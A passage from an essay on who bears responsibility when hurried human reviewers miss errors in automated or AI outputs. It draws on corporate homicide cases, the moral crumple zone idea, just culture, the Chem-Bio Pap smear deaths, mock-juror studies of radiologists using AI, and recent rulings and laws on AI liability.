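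Under Calabresi's test, the supplier or the reviewer is sometimes responsible instead of the organisation. If the supplier could cheaply correct a fault behind 80 of the 120 errors, the supplier should pay for those. If avoiding an error takes only a glance, the reviewer may be able to prevent it at the lowest cost.

American courts have given similar reasons for punishing companies. In *State v. Richard Knutson, Inc* (1995), the Wisconsin Court of Appeals upheld a construction company's homicide conviction after a digger touched a power line and electrocuted a worker. The court said that it is unjust to single out individuals when a crime originates in a company's culture, and that companies can profit by cutting expensive safety precautions. The company had warned its staff about the overhead lines, but had not shut off the power or put up barriers. An organisation does something similar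 when it warns reviewers about automation bias but leaves their throughput target unchanged.

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish, who studies the social effects of technology, names the tendency to blame the person nearest a failure. She compares that person to the part of a car that crumples in a crash to protect the people inside. When an automated system fails, a human operator who had little control over what happened absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the company behind it. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447, in which the operators received confusing information from systems they only partly controlled.

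Some prosecutions fit her description. Van Grunsven (1997), in *Medical Malpractice or Criminal Mistake?*, describes a newborn in Denver who died after a pharmacist misread a prescription and dispensed ten times the intended dose of penicillin. Nurses then injected it into a vein, although it was labelled for injection into a muscle. A grand jury indicted three nurses. Two pleaded guilty to criminally negligent homicide, and a jury acquitted the third. The nurses were the last people who could have caught the pharmacist's mistake, but they had also made a serious mistake themselves.

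Elish's argument rests on selected cases, so it cannot show how often operators are blamed unfairly. It is also weaker where the operator had real control. After the Tempe crash, the operator received probation, while a prosecutor found no basis for charging Uber. That looks like a crumple zone, but the operator could have watched the road.

Ben Green, a scholar of technology policy, examined 41 policies that require human oversight in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) and concluded that people are mostly unable to provide the oversight expected of them. He argues that requiring a reviewer can therefore make a flawed system seem acceptable and let the agency shift responsibility to the reviewer. Green proposes that before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using it at all and show evidence that the proposed oversight works.

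Such evidence would have to come from tests under the conditions in which people will work. A test that allows four minutes per output shows little about how reviewers will perform in a department that allows 78 seconds. Green's proposal would delay some useful systems, and an agency could design a test to make its system look good. But an organisation that has tested its review stage at the working pace can hardly claim later that it was surprised by the results.

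### What a hurried reviewer still owes

Reviewers bear some of the responsibility because some choices are theirs alone, most clearly whether to be honest about what they checked. A doctor with three minutes cannot finish a file that takes nine to read, but can decline to sign a statement that they read it. Marking the case "not fully examined" takes seconds and gives the organisation a warning that it cannot later deny receiving, which makes the organisation easier to hold responsible.

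Professionals also owe a duty to the people their work affects, and an employer's target does not cancel it. Van Grunsven describes a New Zealand anaesthetist, Dr Yogasakaran, who took a drug from the correct drawer during an emergency, but somebody else had put the wrong drug there. He injected it without reading the label, the patient died, and a court convicted him of manslaughter. Expert witnesses said that an anaesthetist should read every label even in an emergency, and reading one takes very little time. A reviewer who approves an output because the system is usually right makes a similar mistake. Whether a lapse like Yogasakaran's deserves a manslaughter conviction is a separate question, and New Zealand later changed its law to require a major departure from the expected standard of care.

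There is some evidence that holding people accountable improves checking. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick, in *Accountability and Automation Bias* (2000), found that people made fewer automation-related errors when held accountable for their overall performance or the accuracy of their decisions. This supports the worry that nobody will take care if the organisation always answers for the errors. But the participants were in a simulation and could respond by checking more, which a reviewer whose target leaves no time to check can do only by missing the target.

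A duty to refuse unsafe work or report it has the same limitation. Debby Day objected to Cigna's pace and could have lost her job. A reviewer can fairly be blamed for staying silent only if speaking up was reasonably safe. Even if speaking up was not safe, the reviewer did not need to falsify a record.

### Just culture

Many hospitals and airlines use an approach called "just culture", which tries to judge people by what they chose to do instead of how badly things turned out. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who developed the version common in American healthcare, distinguishes three kinds of conduct:

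| Conduct | Example in a review department | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Human error | The reviewer reads the letter but misreads a date | Support the person and improve the process |
| At-risk behaviour | The reviewer stops opening attachments because they rarely matter | Coach the person and remove the reason for the shortcut |
| Reckless behaviour | The reviewer knows that a file needs reading, signs it unread and backdates the record | Discipline |

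Most shortcuts under throughput pressure fall into the middle row. The reviewer chooses them, but the target rewards them and experience makes them seem safe. Coaching will achieve little if the target stays. Applying the method only to reviewers would excuse managers, who have the most control and can commit all three kinds of conduct. One manager may miscalculate the staffing, another may raise a target because nothing has gone wrong so far, and a third may keep a target after seeded errors show that detection has collapsed.

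Sidney Dekker, who has written widely on accidents, argues that people draw the line between acceptable and unacceptable conduct rather than discover it, and that the person drawing it is usually a manager or prosecutor with power over the person being judged. The same shortcut can look like normal practice before an accident and recklessness afterwards. Dekker favours asking who was harmed, what they need and who is obliged to provide it. That approach helps an organisation repair damage and learn, but a professional regulator still has to decide whether somebody may keep a licence.

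A Tennessee case shows how differently people can judge the same conduct. In 2017 the nurse RaDonda Vaught gave a patient a paralysing drug instead of a sedative, and the patient died. According to MDedge, she typed "VE" into the medicine cabinet, overrode a safeguard, did not notice that the drug was a powder instead of a liquid, and ignored a warning on the cap. She said nurses at the hospital overrode the cabinet every day. If so, the override was at-risk behaviour that the hospital tolerated, but missing the warnings was not part of any routine.

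In March 2022 the jury convicted her of criminally negligent homicide but not of reckless homicide, MDedge reports. The judge sentenced her to three years of probation and noted that she had accepted responsibility immediately. The American Nurses Association called the verdict a dangerous precedent, according to Consultant360's *Medical Malpractice*. Supporters of just culture share that concern because prosecution gives other nurses a reason to conceal their mistakes.

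Regulators and courts can also disagree. Van Grunsven describes a New York doctor, Gerald Einaugler, who mistook a dialysis tube for a feeding tube. The state's medical conduct board cleared him because the tubes looked alike and the hospital had not sent crucial paperwork, but a jury convicted him of reckless endangerment and wilful neglect. The evidence against him included a delay of more than ten hours in sending the patient to hospital. The similar tubes and missing paperwork explain the original mistake better than the delay.

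### Chem-Bio

A cervical screening laboratory in Wisconsin is a hard test of all these arguments. Its staff read the slides entirely by eye, so it is only an analogy for reviewing automated outputs, but volume, pay and weak checking all contributed to its errors.

Karin Smith and Dolores Geary died of cervical cancer after the laboratory, Chem-Bio, reported their Pap smears as normal. The same technologist had read both women's smears. Van Grunsven, drawing on a magazine investigation, reports that this freelance technologist screened more than 48,000 smears in one year. At $2 a smear, the work paid $96,000, while top staff technologists earned $33,000.

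According to the account, a slide normally requires five minutes. At that rate, 48,000 slides take 4,000 hours, or 16 hours a day for someone working 250 days a year. To finish in eight-hour days, that person would have to screen 192 slides a day, spending two and a half minutes on each.

Betty Setum, who began supervising the work in 1990, said the technologist warned her to be especially careful with case numbers ending in 2, because the laboratory would recheck those slides. A technologist who knows this can read one slide in ten carefully and hurry through the rest, and the rechecks will look fine. In January 1991 Setum found 160 slides in the technologist's work area, half of them marked with the next day's date, which made the day's total appear to be within the legal limit. She had the slides rescreened, and one that had been marked normal showed clumps of abnormal cells. The laboratory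 dismissed the technologist that week.

The technologist was a freelancer paid by the piece, and false dates would have hidden the volume of work from inspectors, so these reports describe more than a person struggling to meet an employer's target. That conduct is hard to class as a slip or a habit on the just culture scale. However, the allegations were never tested at a criminal trial.

The laboratory could have prevented the problem more easily than anyone else. Choosing rechecks at random takes almost no effort, and the laboratory could have seen the volume from its invoices for 48,000 slides. Smith had at least two biopsies that the laboratory reported as free of cancer. Doctors normally interpret biopsies, so one technologist's speed cannot explain all the failures in her case.

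It is also uncertain whether speed explains the misreadings. Geary's smear dated from 1987, and the reports do not show how fast the technologist was working that day. Setum said the slide had almost no normal cells on it. The more obvious the cancer, the less likely it is that a competent person looked at the slide and missed it for lack of time, and the more the reading resembles nominal review. The experts who called the signs obvious may have known what happened to the women, and hindsight could have influenced their judgement, though less so for a slide with so few normal cells.

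An inquest jury recommended charging the laboratory, the technologist and the doctor who oversaw the laboratory with reckless homicide. In April 1995 the district attorney, Michael McCann, charged only the laboratory, saying there had been "no criminal intent on any individual's part". The Spokesman-Review's *Lab Charged With Reckless Homicide* reported that the technologist and the doctor signed agreements that deferred prosecution for six years if they followed certain guidelines. They admitted no crime.

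McCann's explanation is not fully satisfying, because reckless homicide does not require intent to kill. Under Wisconsin law, recklessness means being aware of a substantial and unreasonable risk of death or great bodily harm, while criminal negligence requires only that the accused should have been aware of it. A company also learns and acts through people, so if the laboratory was reckless, somebody there presumably knew of the danger.

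Chem-Bio pleaded no contest in December 1995. Smith's husband said afterwards that "no one's being held accountable" (Los Angeles Times, *Lab Accused of Homicide in Pap Smear Case Pleads No Contest*). The court fined the laboratory $20,000, the maximum, which Judge David Hansher called "$10,000 per life" and "absolutely inadequate" (Los Angeles Times, *Lab Fined in Fatal Pap-Smear Case*).

The fine gave laboratories little reason to change. If 48,000 smears were four times a safe caseload, as the account says, reading them safely would have taken four people. Four top staff technologists would have cost $132,000 in wages, $36,000 more than the freelancer, so one year's saving exceeded the fine. Civil claims cost far more. The families sued the laboratory, its owner, the technologist and the women's health plan, among others, and settled for $3.5 million and $6.3 million, according to the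 Feminist Majority Foundation's *Judge Fines Lab for Deaths Due to Misread Pap Smears*. It is unclear how the defendants divided the settlement costs.

The plea agreement let Chem-Bio appeal on whether a corporation can be charged with homicide and whether the prosecution had come too late. The outcome of that appeal is also unclear, because Van Grunsven's account ends with the fine, and the ruling in the Steenberg case three years later doesn't mention a Chem-Bio decision.

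In the Knutson case, the Wisconsin Court of Appeals held that the word "whoever" in the state's law on negligent vehicular homicide includes corporations. It followed that ruling in the Steenberg case, in which a trailer came loose from a company truck and killed two cyclists. The company required drivers to attach safety chains, but the court upheld its conviction because the company had no procedure, such as a checklist, to make sure they did. Chem-Bio was charged with reckless homicide, so neither ruling strictly settled its case. But both suggest that a written rule offers an organisation little protection if nobody checks whether staff follow it.

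Prosecutors can charge both a company and individuals within it. *Corporate Criminal Liability for Homicide* describes the 1985 trial of Film Recovery Systems in Illinois, in which a judge convicted three executives of murdering an employee and the company of involuntary manslaughter. An appeal court reversed the convictions in 1990 because the verdicts were legally inconsistent, which shows how hard it is to assign different states of mind to a company and the people who run it. At Chem-Bio, the reported facts would have justified holding the technologist responsible for the false dates and the laboratory responsible for the volume and the predictable rechecks.

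### How jurors judge a doctor who disagrees with an AI

An AI's answer can become evidence against the reviewer. Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025) describes an experiment in which more than 1,300 members of the public acted as jurors. In one scenario, a radiologist missed bleeding in a patient's brain.

| What the mock jurors read | Share who sided with the patient |
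|---|---:|
| No AI was involved | Just over 56% |
| The AI missed the bleed too | 50% |
| The AI missed it too, and jurors learned how often its negative results were wrong | About 33% |
| The AI found the bleed | Nearly 75% |

Jurors are partly right to judge the radiologist more harshly for missing a bleed that the AI found, since the AI's finding suggests the bleed was visible. But a sensitive AI also flags many healthy scans, and jurors in a single case do not see the false alarms that the radiologist rightly dismissed. Telling jurors the AI's error rates partly corrects this, so an organisation that measures its system's errors will have evidence that could protect its reviewers as well as its patients.

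A second experiment by the same group tested whether the radiologist's workflow affects mock jurors' verdicts. In both versions, the AI flagged the scan and the radiologist wrongly concluded there was no bleeding. When the radiologist had read the scan only once, after seeing the AI's result, 106 of 142 jurors (75%) sided with the patient. When the radiologist had read it both before and after seeing the result, 74 of 140 (53%) did, according to *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*. Jurors were therefore about 41% more likely to side with the patient after a single reading, slightly less than the "almost 50%" in Penn State's *How AI is integrated into clinical workflow lowers medical liability perception*. The experiment cannot separate the effect of reading twice from the effect of reading before seeing the AI's result.

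Reading twice takes longer, as do other ways of judging before seeing the output. Grayson Baird, one of the researchers, warns that radiologists already have reasons not to disagree with AI, because a wrong disagreement will count against them. Patients then undergo unnecessary tests. Fear of liability could therefore strengthen automation bias, although holding reviewers liable is meant to make them check more carefully.

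Experiments on treatment advice support the same conclusion. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer (2021) gave US adults a case in which a cancer patient was harmed after a doctor accepted or rejected the drug dose an AI recommended. Participants rated how reasonable the doctor's decision was on a scale from 1 to 7. Doctors who gave the standard dose scored 5.77 when the AI had recommended it, but 4.55 when it had recommended an unusual dose. Doctors who gave an unusual dose against the AI's advice scored lowest, at 3.87.

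Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment, mostly in 2023, with 1,202 US adults, 1,358 German adults and 248 German doctors. US participants again preferred doctors who followed standard advice, but the gap between accepting and rejecting it shrank from 1.90 points to 0.71. German doctors, whose colleagues advise the courts there as expert witnesses, showed a gap of 0.72. All three groups judged accepting and rejecting unusual advice about equally. Doctors therefore gain some protection from following an AI that recommends the usual treatment, but they cannot rely on that protection when the advice is unusual.

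Unlike real jurors, these participants did not hear rival experts or discuss the case. The scenarios also leave out throughput pressure, so they don't show whether jurors would be more lenient towards a radiologist with 90 scans to read, or would see the speed as another reason to blame the radiologist. A simple test would be to tell half the participants that the hospital had set the pace.

### Rulings and proposals since 2025

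Some of the first rulings on who answers for unchecked AI output concern lawyers, who vouch for what they file by signing it. In *Lacey v. State Farm* (May 2025), a court-appointed official in California found false citations in a brief that drew on AI research. The official ordered the two law firms to pay about $31,000 but did not penalise the individual lawyers, who had admitted responsibility. In *Johnson v. Dunn* (July 2025), a federal judge in Alabama reprimanded three lawyers over invented citations and removed them from the case. The judge did not penalise their firm, finding that it had acted reasonably to prevent such misuse.

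The contrast between the two rulings supports looking at what each party did instead of always blaming the signer or always blaming the employer. However, throughput pressure was not the basis for either ruling. A firm that banned unchecked AI research but set deadlines that made checking impossible would deserve less credit for its policy.

The RISE Act, a bill introduced in the US Senate in June 2025, would also divide responsibility between professionals and AI developers. It would shield developers from many civil claims when professionals such as doctors use their systems, if the developers disclose enough about how the systems work and where they fail. Professionals would remain responsible for checking the output, which makes sense if they have the time and information to do so. Otherwise, the bill would shift more of the blame onto the people Elish describes.

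The EU has moved further towards holding makers liable. A new Product Liability Directive, which covers software, applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, although in February 2025 the European Commission announced that it would withdraw a separate proposed directive meant to make fault easier to prove in AI cases. Under the new directive, courts may presume a defect or a causal link when technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult. A maker's liability to the injured person is also not reduced when someone else's mistake contributed to the harm, so a maker could not reduce what it owes a patient by blaming a hurried reviewer. The directive does not make an employer liable for setting the pace. To hold the employer liable for that, an injured person still has to prove negligence under national law, including that more time would have prevented the harm.
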